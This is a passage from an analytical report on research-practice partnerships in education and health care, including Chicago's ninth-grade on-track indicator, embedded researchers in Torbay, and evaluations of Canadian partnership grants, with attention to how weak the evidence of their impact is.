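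When researchers in an alliance report results, they are mostly judging the district's policies, whereas those in a design partnership are judging something they helped to make and would naturally like to succeed.

The 2021 report stopped sorting partnerships into types because many now mix these methods. It describes each partnership by its goals, members, approach to research and funding sources.

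### Chicago's on-track indicator

The University of Chicago Consortium on School Research is the alliance that others have copied most. Education Week (2003) reported that it had about 20 staff and an annual budget of $1.8 million, mostly from local foundations. The district shared test scores, attendance rates and grades, and by then the Consortium held records on 1.4 million current and former students. A steering committee kept the researchers working on questions that people in the city wanted answered.

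The Consortium's best-known product is a measure of whether a ninth-grader, usually 14 or 15 years old, is likely to finish high school. *The Preventable Failure* (Roderick, Kelley-Kemple and colleagues, 2021) tells its history. In the late 1990s the Consortium was helping to evaluate GEAR UP, a programme that prepared younger students for college. The programme's administrators wanted to show schools how their former students were doing, but graduation rates arrived five or six years too late to be much use.

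Earlier Consortium research had shown that many students, including some who arrived with adequate skills, began failing courses when they entered high school. Shazia Miller, a researcher there, turned this finding into an indicator under which students were on track if they finished ninth grade with at least five credits, enough to move up to tenth grade, and had failed no more than one semester of a core course.

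The indicator predicted graduation very well. In 2005, 81% of on-track students graduated within four years, compared with 22% of off-track students. Good test scores protected students much less than teachers might have expected. Among students who entered high school with scores in the third quartile, roughly at or above the national average, 35% fell off track, and only about a quarter of those graduated.

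The district added the on-track rate to its school accountability reports in 2003, but the rate hardly changed for four years. Chicago Public Schools acknowledges in *Analysis of Freshman-On-Track and 5-Year Cohort Graduation Rates* that an end-of-year figure had "limited application as a management tool". By the time principals saw it, the students had already failed. When Consortium researchers briefed them in 2005, the city's principals said they didn't have enough information to understand or address the dropout problem in their own schools.

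The researchers then studied what kept students on track, and reported in 2007 that it was chiefly attendance and early help when grades slipped. The district sent a summary to the parents of all 30,000 incoming ninth-graders. Its Office of Graduation Pathways worked with the Consortium on three kinds of report for schools: a watch list of incoming students at risk, a monthly report on students who were having difficulty, and a spring list of those who needed to make up credits. Before these reports, principals could not see new students' earlier grades and attendance, which existed only on paper, and they had no way to link absences to course failures.

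The district let schools decide how to use the reports. Teams of ninth-grade teachers compared notes on the students they shared, and staff tried to find out why a student had stopped coming to class. The on-track rate rose from 58% in 2007 to 89% in 2017. It rose every year from 2007 to 2013, even though the school system's leadership changed five times. The five-year graduation rate rose 19 percentage points between 2011 and 2017, to 78%.

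### How much credit the research deserves

A measure can predict graduation without giving schools a way to raise it. Critics of the indicator argued that students who fail courses may have lost interest in school long before, so helping them through ninth grade would only delay their dropping out. Schools might also improve the rate by passing students who had learned little.

To test this, Roderick and colleagues examined 20 high schools that had improved early and sharply. In 17 of them, the on-track rate for students who entered in 2008 was 11 points higher than in 2004–06. Those students were also 12 points more likely than earlier ones to be on track in tenth grade and 11 points more likely in eleventh, and the graduation rate rose from 44% to 57%. Average scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, stayed the same even though many more students reached the grade in which they took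 it. This is good evidence that the schools were not simply passing students who hadn't earned it.

But the schools were chosen because they had improved, and there was no comparison group. The figures also suggest that getting more students on track explains only part of the gain. At the start, 52% of ninth-graders in the 17 schools were on track, and 16% of the off-track students graduated on time. That implies a graduation rate of about 70% for on-track students. If 11 more students in every hundred had graduated at that rate rather than at 16%, the schools would have gained about six graduates per hundred students, not 13. Either the schools were improving in other ways, or the attention to ninth grade also helped students whose on-track status did not change.

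Allensworth, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *High School Graduation Rates through Two Decades of District Change*, looked for other explanations across the city. Better-prepared students accounted for all of the improvement before 2006, but not for the later gains. Changes in how the district coded its data could explain some of the rise between 2005 and 2008, and new schools explained little. They concluded that most of the gain came from how students did in high school, though better preparation could account for about half of the increase in on-track rates over the latest four years. Graduation rates were also rising nationally, from 71–74% in the 1990s to 82% in 2014, but Chicago's rose faster than most.

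All of these researchers belonged to the Consortium or worked with it, so they were assessing the effects of their own organisation's idea. Randomised trials outside Chicago provide a more independent test of early-warning systems, and their results are weaker. In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) assigned 73 Midwestern high schools with 37,671 students either to adopt such a system or to carry on as usual. After a year, 10% of students in schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the other schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. The share of students with too few credits to be on track was 14% in both groups. However, most schools had put only part of the system in place, and the results cover only a short period.

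The Institute of Education Sciences' *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (2012) describes the plan for a second trial, in Alabama. The Institute, the research arm of the US Department of Education, provided nearly $3.5 million for it. The researchers gave high schools a half-time staff member to run a team that monitored ninth-graders. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* reports the results from 41 schools. The teams had no significant effect on attendance rates or credits earned, the two outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, although fewer students were chronically absent. Peetz Stephens (2025), in *This Intervention Cut Course Failures by a Third*, reported much larger improvements in more than 50 schools using similar methods, but these were changes over two years in the participating schools, while attendance was recovering nationally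 from the pandemic.

Chicago's gains were probably real, and the research probably contributed to them. Without it, principals would have had no on-track indicator to manage by, and the on-track rate began to climb when they received usable data. The measure also clearly passed from research into practice, and the district was still using it in 2024, when it raised the standard to 6.5 credits and no more than one failed semester in any course, according to the To & Through Project (2025), a University of Chicago group that works on the same problem.

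It is harder to say what partnership contributed. The high-school principals who eventually used the indicator had not asked for it. The alliance was more than a decade old when the district adopted the measure, and the adoption made no visible difference for four years. Some principals worked especially closely with the researchers through the Network for College Success and helped develop detailed reports on their own schools. The researchers then produced these reports for every high school in the city, and most of the 20 early improvers were outside the network. So a fairly small group may have needed to work together to make the research usable, after which ordinary distribution could bring it into use at many other schools.

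### Trials of what partnerships build

Design partnerships have produced teaching programmes that did well in trials. The best-known is Word Generation, developed by the Strategic Education Research Partnership, an organisation that brings researchers and school districts together. The programme teaches middle-school students academic vocabulary that is used across subjects such as science and history but that no single teacher is responsible for. Coburn, Penuel and Farrell report strong evidence from a randomised trial that it works. The same organisation and a group of districts developed algebra materials that improved students' understanding of the concepts. Results from comparison-group studies of other RPPs' science units were also promising.

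These trials show that the programmes work, but they do not test the partnerships. In a trial of Word Generation, some students get the programme and others get their usual lessons. The difference between the groups is the effect of the programme, and it would be the same if one professor had written the same programme alone. To find out what partnership added, researchers would have to compare programmes developed by partnerships with programmes developed by researchers alone for the same problem. As Coburn and her co-authors say, nobody knows whether the results would have been different without the partnership. Many programmes developed by partnerships have never had a trial, so the successful ones may not be typical.

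A trial also provides little evidence about transfer, because the researchers recruit the schools, train the teachers and check that they follow the programme, and all of that support may disappear when the trial ends. Advocates expect programmes to be easier to use, and therefore to last longer, when teachers have helped to design them. Coburn and her co-authors found little systematic research on whether districts keep and spread these programmes.

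Few studies have examined partnerships themselves. In several, taking part went with better access to research. The evidence on whether district leaders then used the research was mixed, with extensive use in some cases and limited use in others. Most of this work consists of single case studies, and much of the writing on how partnerships operate comes from researchers describing their own. (Public health has gone further, with a randomised trial of community partnerships.)

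### What funded partnerships reported

The largest body of evidence on education partnerships comes from the joint grants that the Institute of Education Sciences began offering in 2013. Each grant lasted two years and paid for exploratory research. Farrell, Davidson and colleagues (2018) studied the first 27 partnerships for *A Descriptive Study of the IES Researcher–Practitioner Partnerships in Education Research Program*. They surveyed 62 researchers and 52 practitioners (78% of those they approached) and interviewed 95 of them.

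Almost all the participants said they would join another partnership. Most of the practitioners thought they had become better at using research, and almost all the researchers thought they had become better at meeting practitioners' needs. In about a third of the partnerships, someone reported that the work had contributed to a new or revised policy. That is instrumental use, though Farrell and colleagues relied on the partners' own accounts.

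They also compared district leaders in the partnerships with a nationally representative sample of school and district leaders. The two groups reported using research in similar ways, but leaders in partnerships less often used it to persuade others of a view. They more often reported "process use", which means adopting researchers' habits, such as collecting data systematically, in their own work.

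This comparison gives little support to the claim that partnership raises instrumental use, but it is not strong evidence against it. The district leaders in partnerships described their organisations as less research-minded than the national sample did, so they may have started further behind. Most partners had also worked together before the grant, and 19 of the 27 partnerships already had data-sharing agreements, so it is hard to separate the effect of the grant from that of the earlier relationship. Farrell and colleagues say that their study cannot show whether the programme worked.

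Practitioners named three main difficulties: staff turnover, the different pace at which researchers and schools work, and involving people with the authority to act on the findings. Only half said they had enough time to make sense of new information from their partners.

### Failures in Tennessee and Massachusetts

In *Five Ways RPPs Can Fail and How to Avoid Them*, Booker, Conaway and Schwartz (2019) describe such difficulties as insiders. Booker and Schwartz worked for Tennessee's education department, and Conaway worked for Massachusetts's. All three support RPPs but doubt that most will live up to their promise.

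They warn researchers not to begin by asking an agency what it needs to know, even though this seems like the obvious way to let knowledge users choose the question. Officials mostly want to know whether their current programmes work, but they have rarely set those programmes up so that anyone could find out. The researchers then have to explain that they can't answer the question they asked for.

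Tennessee had a better experience when researchers and state officials kept revising the question. Matt Ronfeldt of the University of Michigan developed a method for judging the state's teacher-training programmes, but officials had to publish ratings quickly and used a simpler one. He then proposed to measure how much mentors affected the student teachers they supervised. Officials objected that the answer would not tell them how to find better mentors. Together they applied for a grant to study that problem, which proved more useful to both sides and led to randomised trials of ways to recruit and train mentors.

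In a Massachusetts project, researchers involved only some of the likely users of their findings. State officials helped to design a study of how teachers' training related to their later performance, and they used the findings to change how the state approved and monitored training programmes. The researchers also wrote a report for each programme and presented these reports at a webinar. Nobody asked a question, and very few programmes seem to have acted on their reports. Programme staff had not helped to design the study or the reports. This fits the theory that people use research they have helped to shape, though training programmes may also have had less reason than the state to welcome a comparison of their graduates.

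A scheme that succeeds in a trial can still fail to spread if the officials who supported it leave. In Tennessee, researchers and department leaders designed a scheme that paired teachers so that one could help the other with particular skills. Schools in one district that were randomly assigned to the scheme made gains, and the partners applied for money to extend it across the state. During the application, the commissioner, an assistant commissioner and nearly the whole teacher evaluation team were replaced. The new leaders had other priorities, few schools joined, and the researchers could not tell whether the scheme worked on a larger scale. Booker and colleagues cite an average tenure of 3.2 years for the head of a state education department, which is shorter than many research grants.

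Other failures came from how researchers reported their results. Massachusetts paid the research firm Abt Associates to evaluate longer school days. The researchers were learning things in schools all year, but the contract required only an annual report. It ran to about 200 pages and arrived the following February, too late to affect decisions. In their next project, the researchers briefed officials in person as results came in. Researchers can also obscure their most useful result with technical detail. A team in Tennessee gave officials a presentation full of regression models, but the state later changed its guidance because of one simple statistic: half of teachers rated the tasks they set as high quality when experts rated them low.

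Booker and colleagues think partnerships need "brokers", people whose job is to keep the two sides working together and to notice problems like these. Brokers also protect each side from the other by reminding researchers that an agency will not want every question answered, and officials that researchers must be able to publish whatever they find. An agency that can decline questions still has considerable influence over what the public learns.

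### The federal cuts of 2025

Partnerships have long had trouble paying for this work. Booker and colleagues note that many research grants do not cover a broker inside an agency. When Farrell and colleagues surveyed the 27 federally funded partnerships, most had continued or planned to, but only six had won new funding. Five had applied unsuccessfully, ten intended to apply, and six had no plans to apply.

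In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, worth $881 million, according to The Washington Times (2025). One item the Education Department singled out was $3 million for "a report that showed prior reports were not utilized by schools". Employees said the Institute was being all but shut down, according to NPR's *Trump administration targets Education Department research arm in latest cuts* (2025).

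The Institute's ten Regional Education Laboratories, which fund research partnerships with states and districts, at first seemed to have kept their contracts (Education Week, 2025), but the department soon cancelled those too. *Months After Deep Cuts, Education Researchers See Reason for Cautious Optimism* (Toppo) reported that a lawsuit had won the laboratories a short reprieve, and that the department planned to reinstate 20 of the more than 100 research contracts it had cancelled. The Midwestern laboratory had designed the 73-school trial of early-warning systems with an alliance on dropout prevention. Abt, the Massachusetts partner, significantly scaled back its education evaluations and laid off staff, according to KVIA.

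The Institute also went more than 15 months without announcing a research grant competition, until the summer of 2026 (Education Week, 2026). The White House had held back $224 million of the Institute's 2025 funding until May, and any of it still unspent at the end of September could expire.

These reports cover numbers of contracts and dollars, not how many partnerships closed. They show that a government can cut off much of the money within days, for reasons unrelated to how well any partnership is working. A long-term commitment between a university and a school district therefore depends on the grants that pay for the researchers' time. The Chicago Consortium was less exposed because foundations paid for most of its work, although foundations can also withdraw funding. The on-track indicator is safer still, because Chicago's schools calculate it from their own records and could keep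 using it if the Consortium lost its funding.

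## Researchers who work inside the organisation

In most IKT projects and RPPs, researchers and practitioners work in different places and meet to discuss a shared project. An embedded researcher works inside the practice organisation as a member of its team, often while still employed by a university. The researcher attends the team's ordinary meetings, uses its data and can tell managers about a result long before it appears in a journal. Outside evaluators in AI labs are in a similar position, but their job is only to judge the work, whereas embedded researchers usually also help to improve it.

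### The researcher-in-residence model

The best-known version in health care is the researcher-in-residence, which Martin Marshall, a British general practitioner and academic, promoted with colleagues from 2014. The protocol for *Group clinics for young adults with diabetes*, a study that used the model, lists three defining features. The researcher belongs to the front-line team, makes an explicit theoretical and practical contribution, and negotiates between different bodies of expertise.

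*The role of embedded research in quality improvement* (Vindrola-Padros, Pape and colleagues, 2016) describes Marshall's researcher as a core member of the team who shares responsibility for whether an improvement project succeeds. The researcher's contribution may be quite ordinary. In *Bridging the gap between research evidence and its implementation*, a set of case studies from public health, one practitioner was grateful for a literature review that would have taken much longer without the researcher.

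The negotiation is about what counts as evidence and what that evidence means locally. Managers, nurses and researchers may trust different kinds of evidence, and under this model the researcher's view does not automatically take priority. *Transforming community nursing services in the UK* describes a researcher who joined a pilot of a new nursing service in East London in 2017. The researcher discussed emerging evidence with the nurses and the programme's steering group so that they could use it while the pilot was still running. The researcher's main role was to help the programme achieve its objectives, but the same person was also evaluating it. Marshall acknowledged that working this closely with a team might put scientific objectivity at risk.

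### Pay, access and early results

Employment arrangements vary considerably. Marshall, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising the impact of health services research*, examined 45 schemes in British health settings. Universities held the researchers' contracts in about half of them and the National Health Service (NHS) in about a quarter. Only about a tenth used joint appointments. *Embedding Researchers into Local Government Public Health Teams* describes a scheme that placed researchers in 23 local government settings in England, with the national research funder in the role a university would usually have.

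Researchers employed by a university may still depend on a hospital for part of their funding. Coates and Mickan (2019), in *The embedded researcher model in Australian healthcare settings*, surveyed 104 current and former embedded researchers in public hospitals. Half worked mainly for a university and half mainly for a health organisation. Health organisations paid the full cost of about two-thirds of their own researchers, and between 30% and 50% of the cost of about four-fifths of the university researchers. Most respondents reported to a director or the head of a clinical service, and some reported to managers in both organisations.

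In return, the researcher sees things that a visitor would probably miss, because people prepare for visitors, and visitors attend only the meetings they are told about. Vindrola-Padros and colleagues describe two researchers who worked as temporary officials at the US National Science Foundation, where they could watch internal events and question staff about them. Another researcher, in an English local authority, worked as the project manager's equal on some tasks and as a junior on others, and at times was not attached to the project team. Moving between these positions let him hear from staff at different levels.

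Embedded researchers can also share findings earlier. They can raise a problem in conversation, present partial results at a regular meeting and hear from staff what they have misunderstood. The evaluators of longer school days in Massachusetts, whose report came too late, had no such routine. But an organisation may act on early results before anyone outside it has checked them.

### What reviewers have found

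Vindrola-Padros and colleagues ran two searches for articles published between 1937 and November 2015. The searches produced more than 4,500 records, from which they kept 17 articles, eight about health care and nine about other fields, mostly education. They recorded each article's definition of embedded research and the perceived benefits and challenges it reported. They did not compare organisations with and without embedded researchers, and they called for rigorous evaluation of costs and benefits.

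Coates and Mickan went back to the eight health articles and judged that none gave any empirical insight into how the model works. Three were editorials or discussion papers, three were papers on method and one was a study protocol. The eighth was a study of intensive care for newborn babies, largely unrelated to the subject except that one of its authors had been an embedded researcher.

Marshall and colleagues (2022) found 47 papers on embedded research and narrowed a list of 90 possible British schemes to 45. To qualify, a scheme had to place experienced researchers physically in a health setting for significant periods, to produce knowledge of direct use to the organisation. The team interviewed people from 12 schemes and followed four for a year, with 46 formal interviews. They found plenty of enthusiasm but little systematic evidence of effectiveness, and concluded that it was too soon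 to tell how well such schemes work. This is a fairly cautious conclusion, given that Marshall had promoted the model and another member of the team had helped to lead one of the four schemes.

Evidence is lacking partly because many schemes changed their aims as they went along and did much of their work informally. *Capturing the Role of Context in Complex System Change*, written after three years of such work in Devon, reports that the researchers' efforts were hard to record because so many of their exchanges with staff were unplanned. For example, if a chance remark changes a manager's mind, it is unlikely that anyone will write it down.

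Studies from 2025 still rely mostly on what embedded researchers themselves report. For *The joys and frustrations of life as an embedded researcher*, Stansfield, Kneale and Edwards (2025) had nine researchers in English local authorities keep a diary for a week, and five of them did so a second time. In *Funding model for embedded research*, Vitous, Burgan and colleagues (2025) evaluated a programme in the US Department of Veterans Affairs by studying how it affected the investigators it funded and what challenges they faced. In *Implementation and development of an embedded researcher program*, a case study of rural Australian health services, King, Beks and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research had paid little attention to the outcomes of such programmes in rural areas.

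### Two researchers in Torbay

An evaluation from south-west England is more useful than most because it also includes the views of the people who worked with the researchers. In October 2015 the hospital trust in Torbay and South Devon merged with local community health services and adult social care. The new organisation was introducing more than 30 changes to its services, and from April 2016 two part-time researchers worked there to study some of them. *Reflections on the Researcher-in-Residence model co-producing knowledge for action*, by Gradinger, Elston and colleagues, describes the first two years.

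The University of Plymouth employed and supervised both researchers. One was a public health consultant skilled in data analysis, and the other was a social scientist trained in ethnography, the close observation of people in their own setting. A local medical charity provided the core funding, with contributions from the trust and a national research programme. The researchers joined the trust's quality improvement team on honorary contracts, which gave them full access to its services and data. They also got NHS email addresses and badges. They met regularly off site with two academic supervisors and reported every two months to a group of managers from across the local health system.

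Over the two years, the researchers worked with 124 people for a total of 874 hours and gave about two presentations of emerging findings a month. The clearest case of instrumental use involved a programme in which voluntary organisations employed "wellbeing coordinators" to support people before they became ill. The researchers helped the programme's staff collect data and sort out ethical and privacy arrangements. Gradinger and colleagues say the resulting evaluation led to the programme's renewal in spring 2018. The programme's partners co-authored that evaluation, so it was not an independent test of whether the programme deserved renewal.

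The researchers then sent an anonymous survey to 80 people who had worked closely with them, and 50 replied. Of the respondents, 53% thought the researchers had made a moderate or great difference to the use of evidence, and the answers were similar for new ways of thinking and for research skills. The figure fell to 44% for the organisation's strategy or culture and to 39% for operations and planning, the category closest to a change in routine practice. As in other partnerships, respondents saw more change in what people think and know than in what the organisation does.

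Even these figures probably overstate the researchers' effect. The survey went only to people who had engaged with them, and it was partly meant to build a business case for continuing to pay for them. If the 30 people who did not reply had noticed little effect, about a third of those surveyed would have noticed at least a moderate effect on the use of evidence, and about a quarter on operations. The two researchers, their supervisors and the trust's improvement lead wrote the evaluation themselves. They acknowledge that a single case has limits and that concrete improvements are hard to attribute to the researchers' work.

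Their field notes give a more candid account than the survey. In June 2017 the team met senior executives to discuss its 12-month report. The executives mainly wanted to know whether the new model of care worked, and were disappointed that they could not learn this from the report. One of the researchers was not sure the executives had read it. The service changes needed several years before anyone could measure detailed outcomes, but few people in the organisation had recognised this at the start.

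After that report, the two sides agreed to narrow the research from the whole system to one locality and two services. Gradinger and colleagues say this was because two part-time researchers could not do everything in the original plan, but they also report that some senior managers seemed uncomfortable with research on the system as a whole. Both reasons may be true, which makes this sort of influence hard to detect. A manager who replied to the survey thought the researchers' impact depended on what senior management was "willing to hear".

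### How the role goes wrong

The most obvious problem is that two organisations want different things from one person. Coates and Mickan surveyed 59 researchers with a formal post in both a university and a health organisation. Just under half said they struggled to manage the demands of both, and just over a quarter said the two organisations' expectations were often in conflict. *Challenges and enablers of the embedded researcher model* reports the written answers to the same survey. Respondents explained that hospitals want answers to local problems but universities reward research with wide impact. One said that colleagues in quality improvement found the work "too researchy" and colleagues in research found it "not researchy enough".

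Divided loyalty can also affect what researchers study and publish. Vindrola-Padros and colleagues cite researchers who hesitated to design a study that might make their hosts look bad. Others found that internal rules could stop them publishing anything the host considered harmful, or that the host might own the intellectual property in their work.

Embedded researchers can also lose their research time to the daily work of the service, and this shows in their timetables well before it shows in their results. In the written answers, respondents mentioned competing clinical work or lack of time 54 times, 35 of them by people whose main employer was a health organisation. Some respondents did much of their research unpaid, in their own time.

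The university can draw the researcher's effort away from practice too. Of the activities Coates and Mickan asked about, researchers were least consistent in suggesting ways for clinicians to apply findings, which is much of the reason for embedding them. Two-thirds said their health organisation counted published papers, and nearly as many said it counted grants. Hardly any mentioned a measure of whether practice had changed. *Embedded Research Fellows*, a commentary on a Canadian fellowship, points out that a talk to a hospital board is arguably more influential than one at an academic conference. Researchers may still choose the conference if their next job depends on publications.

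Loss of critical distance is harder to notice because it can look like success. Five months into the Torbay project, one of the researchers noted with approval that the chair of a meeting had said "we" in a way that included them. This trust gave the researchers access to people and information, but it may also make it unpleasant to tell colleagues that their project has failed. The researchers wore NHS badges with NHS staff and sometimes wore university badges with other people to convey independence. Gradinger and colleagues admit that insider status could have affected their judgement, and that they ended up evaluating services whose staff and leaders seemed more engaged.

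They also disclose that they reported several evaluations of discontinued pilots only inside the organisation. The reason may be innocent, since a small pilot that has ended rarely makes a strong journal article. But outsiders can read about the service that won renewal and not about the ones that closed. Anyone reviewing the published work would get too favourable a picture of the trust's new services, even if everything published were accurate.

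Some researchers have the opposite problem and never really belong anywhere. Of 97 who answered a question about groups within the health organisation, eight said they belonged to none. One respondent's university employer never asked about the role, and the hospital assumed the university was taking care of it. The respondent wrote that people in such posts "operate in a vacuum". Marshall and colleagues found that embedded researchers put a great deal of hidden emotional effort into managing their professional identity and sense of belonging. When the Australian researchers said where they got support, they named academic colleagues 56 times and their direct line manager ten times.

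Short contracts make all of this worse. The Torbay team recommends an introductory period of at least three months, but its own researchers needed six to twelve. On a two-year contract, that would leave twelve to eighteen months of full work, some of which the researcher would spend looking for another job. Many of the Australian researchers employed by health organisations had temporary, grant-funded posts. Of the 71 still in post, 40% had been there for less than two years, partly because some hospitals had only recently begun creating such posts.

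When the researcher leaves, the relationships and much of the local knowledge go too. The Torbay project was supposed to leave the organisation able to evaluate its own services without academic help. The researchers advised staff on study design and ran workshops for carers and volunteers on interviewing. After two years, Gradinger and colleagues could not say whether any of this would last without the researchers. The trust chose to pay for two more years, which suggests that it valued the researchers and still needed them.

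### Supervision, terms and pairs

The usual protection against divided loyalty and isolation is a supervisor outside the host organisation. In Torbay, the academic supervisors' role was to question the researchers' interpretations. *What Works, for Whom, in What Circumstances and Why*, an evaluation of community mental health services in Somerset, had supervisors from a university, a mental health research charity and NHS England. Gradinger and colleagues argue that the post itself should also be academic, which they consider crucial to impartiality.

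The Australian survey offers some indirect support. Of the researchers whose main employer was a health organisation, 60% had a PhD, compared with 90% of those employed by universities. They also complained more often about a lack of mentoring, and all 45 complaints about unsupportive line managers came from them. However, the two groups rated their role and the surrounding research culture similarly, with no statistically significant differences. University employment did not seem to reduce role conflict either. Both groups were about equally likely to report struggling with two sets of demands, although only 14 of the 59 who answered worked mainly for a health organisation. An academic supervisor may well help with isolation and research skills, but the survey did not measure whether having one makes researchers more willing to report bad news.

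Another common recommendation is to agree terms at the start. Vindrola-Padros and colleagues suggest written guidelines on the researcher's role, the kinds of study allowed, the timetable and how to give feedback. Their list omits the right to publish, although they name restrictions on publishing as one of the main challenges. Gradinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle everything in advance when services keep changing, and they found regular meetings essential. Their objection makes sense for research questions, which have to change with events, but it is much weaker for publication, because a host can promise at the start not to block unwelcome findings, whatever the questions turn out to be. Neither team tested whether such an agreement changes what researchers publish.

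*Embedding research (ER) led by nurses, midwives and allied health professionals* reports that earlier schemes mostly placed one person temporarily for a single project. Torbay used two researchers so that they could keep each other company and check each other's interpretations. Each kept field notes independently so that they could compare accounts of the organisation. Gradinger and colleagues call this support crucial, but they had no solo researcher to compare it with, and a pair costs more. Two colleagues who share an office and a funder may also come to overlook the same things.

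An Australian programme separated some of the roles that the Torbay researchers combined. *Embedding an economist in regional and rural health services* sets out a plan to place health economists in six health organisations to improve local spending decisions. Three social scientists were to evaluate the programme, so that the economists would not be the only people judging whether their work was useful. The separation was only partial, because the evaluators belonged to the same core team and the plan deliberately blurred the line between researchers and health service staff.

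Fixed terms have the least evidence behind them. In principle, a researcher who knows when they will leave has less reason to please the host, and a successor would look at the organisation afresh. But a term short enough to prevent attachment may end soon after the researcher has learned how the organisation works. None of these evaluations tracked whether researchers became less critical the longer they stayed, and none varied one safeguard at a time. *Relational aspects of building capacity in economic evaluation*, an evaluation of the economist programme, cites a complaint that writers on embedded research describe its principles without separating its components. Torbay had a university employer, outside supervisors, charity funding and a pair of researchers, but its evaluations of discontinued pilots were still not shared outside the organisation.

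## Does partnership raise the use of research?

Most of the evidence on IKT, RPPs and embedded researchers comes from people who took part in them. They usually think the work was worthwhile, but they cannot know what would have happened without a partnership. Some studies of health care and government give better evidence of whether partnership raises the use of research, because they compare partnered research with something else or check what organisations did after the research ended.

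### What a fair test needs

The first requirement is a comparison group. Suppose 40 hospitals want fewer patients to return within a month of going home. Researchers could work as partners with 20 of them. For the other 20, they could study the same problem on their own and then send out the findings. Both approaches should cost about the same, or the test would partly measure the effect of a larger budget. Without the second group, nobody could tell how many hospitals would have changed their discharge procedures anyway. Organisations often adopt a policy without any help from researchers. In a Brazilian experiment described below, 32% of the local governments in the control group were using the policy that the researchers recommended to the others.

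The test also needs a measure of use that does not depend on what the partners say. A manager who has spent three years on a joint project has reasons to say that it influenced the hospital, and so does a researcher who must report to the funder. It would be better to check whether each hospital's current discharge form includes the step the study tested. Even this can mislead, because a hospital that uses the research will leave the step out if the study found that it does not work. The measure therefore has to show whether the hospital's decisions followed the evidence.

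Finally, the test has to account for partners being volunteers. A hospital that agrees to work with researchers may be better run, or may have a manager who already wants to change the procedure. The bias can also run the other way if the organisations that join are less research-minded to begin with, as may have happened in the federally funded education partnerships. Researchers can solve the problem by recruiting only willing hospitals and choosing at random which of them get a partner, although the result would then apply only to willing hospitals. If they cannot randomise, they should at least count every partnership that began, including those that collapsed.

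None of the studies discussed here meets all these requirements in a test of partnership itself.

### What reviewers found when they looked for tests

Gagliardi, Berta and colleagues (2016) planned a systematic review for *Integrated knowledge translation (IKT) in health care*, but their first searches found so few evaluations that they did a scoping review instead, which maps the research on a subject without pooling results or judging quality. They screened 14,754 titles and read 106 articles in full. They excluded 57 of these for lacking a partnership between researchers and decision-makers, and another 17 for lacking an evaluation. They kept 13 studies.

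Of the 13 studies, five used mixed methods, five were case studies and three were interview studies. The most common benefit, reported in seven, was that researchers and decision-makers had become better at working together. Only four studies assessed whether anyone had used research in making decisions. Of all 13, two reported an influence on policy, one reported an influence on services, and one reported that policymakers had not used the research.

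Gagliardi and colleagues also looked for features that successful partnerships had in common, and found none. Seven of the partnerships had dedicated government funding, some of them through large national programmes in Britain and the Netherlands. Two of the seven reported only good outcomes, four reported mixed ones, and one reported poor results or none. Partnerships that were older or used more kinds of meeting did not seem to do better. In one study, decision-makers took part throughout the research and every reported outcome was good, but three other studies also reported only good outcomes when decision-makers took part in only some stages.

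Thirteen studies are far too few to show that these features make no difference, especially since many of the articles left out basic details such as who attended the meetings. But the review shows that little evidence on outcomes supported the standard advice to involve knowledge users from start to finish.

A later review of public health, *Integrated Knowledge Translation with Public Health Policy Makers* (Lawrence, Bishop and Curran, 2019), had the same difficulty. It screened 3,848 citations and kept 20 articles. The researchers who wrote those articles believed that knowledge users had improved the research and its potential impact, but the review found no evaluation data to corroborate this. All but one of the articles treated knowledge users as a single group, so officials' contributions could not be separated from those of patients or clinicians. These articles therefore cannot show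 whether partners with the authority to act made a difference.

The record is similar for research funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. By 2022, 17 published studies from this research had described some form of knowledge sharing between researchers and clinicians, managers, officials or patients. Seven reported that the exchange had produced new knowledge. Only one, which used an embedded model, provided evidence of a change in practice. *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (2024), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), summarises an article with similar findings for policy more widely. The article found that schemes to bring researchers and policymakers together tended not to draw on existing evidence, and that most had not been evaluated.

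These reviews don't settle whether partnership raises the use of research. A partnership may change a hospital's practice without anyone writing an article about it, and an evaluation that ends with the grant will miss later changes. But reviewers who searched thousands of records found strikingly few attempts to check, even after decades of advocacy for partnership.

### Canada's partnership grants and ordinary grants

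CIHR, the Canadian funder, was better placed to compare the two kinds of research because it paid for both. McLean, Graham and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the performance and impact of public knowledge translation funding interventions*, describe its three main types of partnership grant. One paid up to C$100,000 for a review of existing research. Another paid up to C$100,000 a year for two years to put knowledge into practice. The largest paid up to C$400,000 over three years for research on health systems and required partners to contribute at least 20% or 30% of the budget, depending on the province. CIHR's ordinary grants let researchers choose the question and required no partner.

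McLean and Tucker report the results in *Evaluation of CIHR's Knowledge Translation Funding Program*. In 2011 they surveyed researchers with partnership grants and compared the answers with those from a 2009 survey of researchers with ordinary grants. The wider evaluation drew on 379 survey responses, 37 interviews and five case studies (McLean and Graham 2014, *Progress in understanding the role of the funding agency*).

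The partnership grants changed who took part. Health care managers helped to develop the research question in 51% of the partnered projects, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones. Many ordinary grants fund laboratory biology, where a hospital manager would have little to contribute, so a fairer comparison excludes biomedical research. That raises the figure for ordinary grants only to 7%.

The survey also asked researchers whom their work had influenced and how much it had contributed to CIHR's goals. The table gives the percentage who reported each result.

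| Result reported by researchers | Partnership grants | All ordinary grants | Ordinary grants outside biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced health care managers | 56% | 10% | 28% |
| Influenced federal or provincial representatives | 38% | 7% | 15% |
| Influenced health practitioners | 54% | 31% | 60% |
| Influenced patients | 32% | 24% | 51% |
| Strengthened the health system "to a great extent" | 35% | 9% | 15% |
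| Led to real-world applications "to a great extent" | 38% | 25% | 40% |

McLean and Tucker conclude that partnership grants are more likely to influence knowledge users and lead to real-world applications. Their figures support the first claim for managers and government representatives, the people IKT is designed to reach. They also write that researchers with partnership grants were more likely to report influencing practitioners and patients, even compared with researchers who held ordinary grants outside biomedicine, but their table shows the opposite for both groups. Timing may explain some of the reversal, since many researchers with partnership grants answered that it was too soon to tell.

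The last row is the closest to instrumental use, and it shows similar results for the two kinds of grant when biomedical research is excluded. Including researchers who answered "to some extent" gives ordinary grants a much higher figure, 86% to 48%, but that gap is misleading. The 2011 survey let researchers answer that their work might lead to applications in future, which just over half did, while the earlier survey did not offer that answer. McLean and Tucker acknowledge that this could make the partnership grants look worse than they were.

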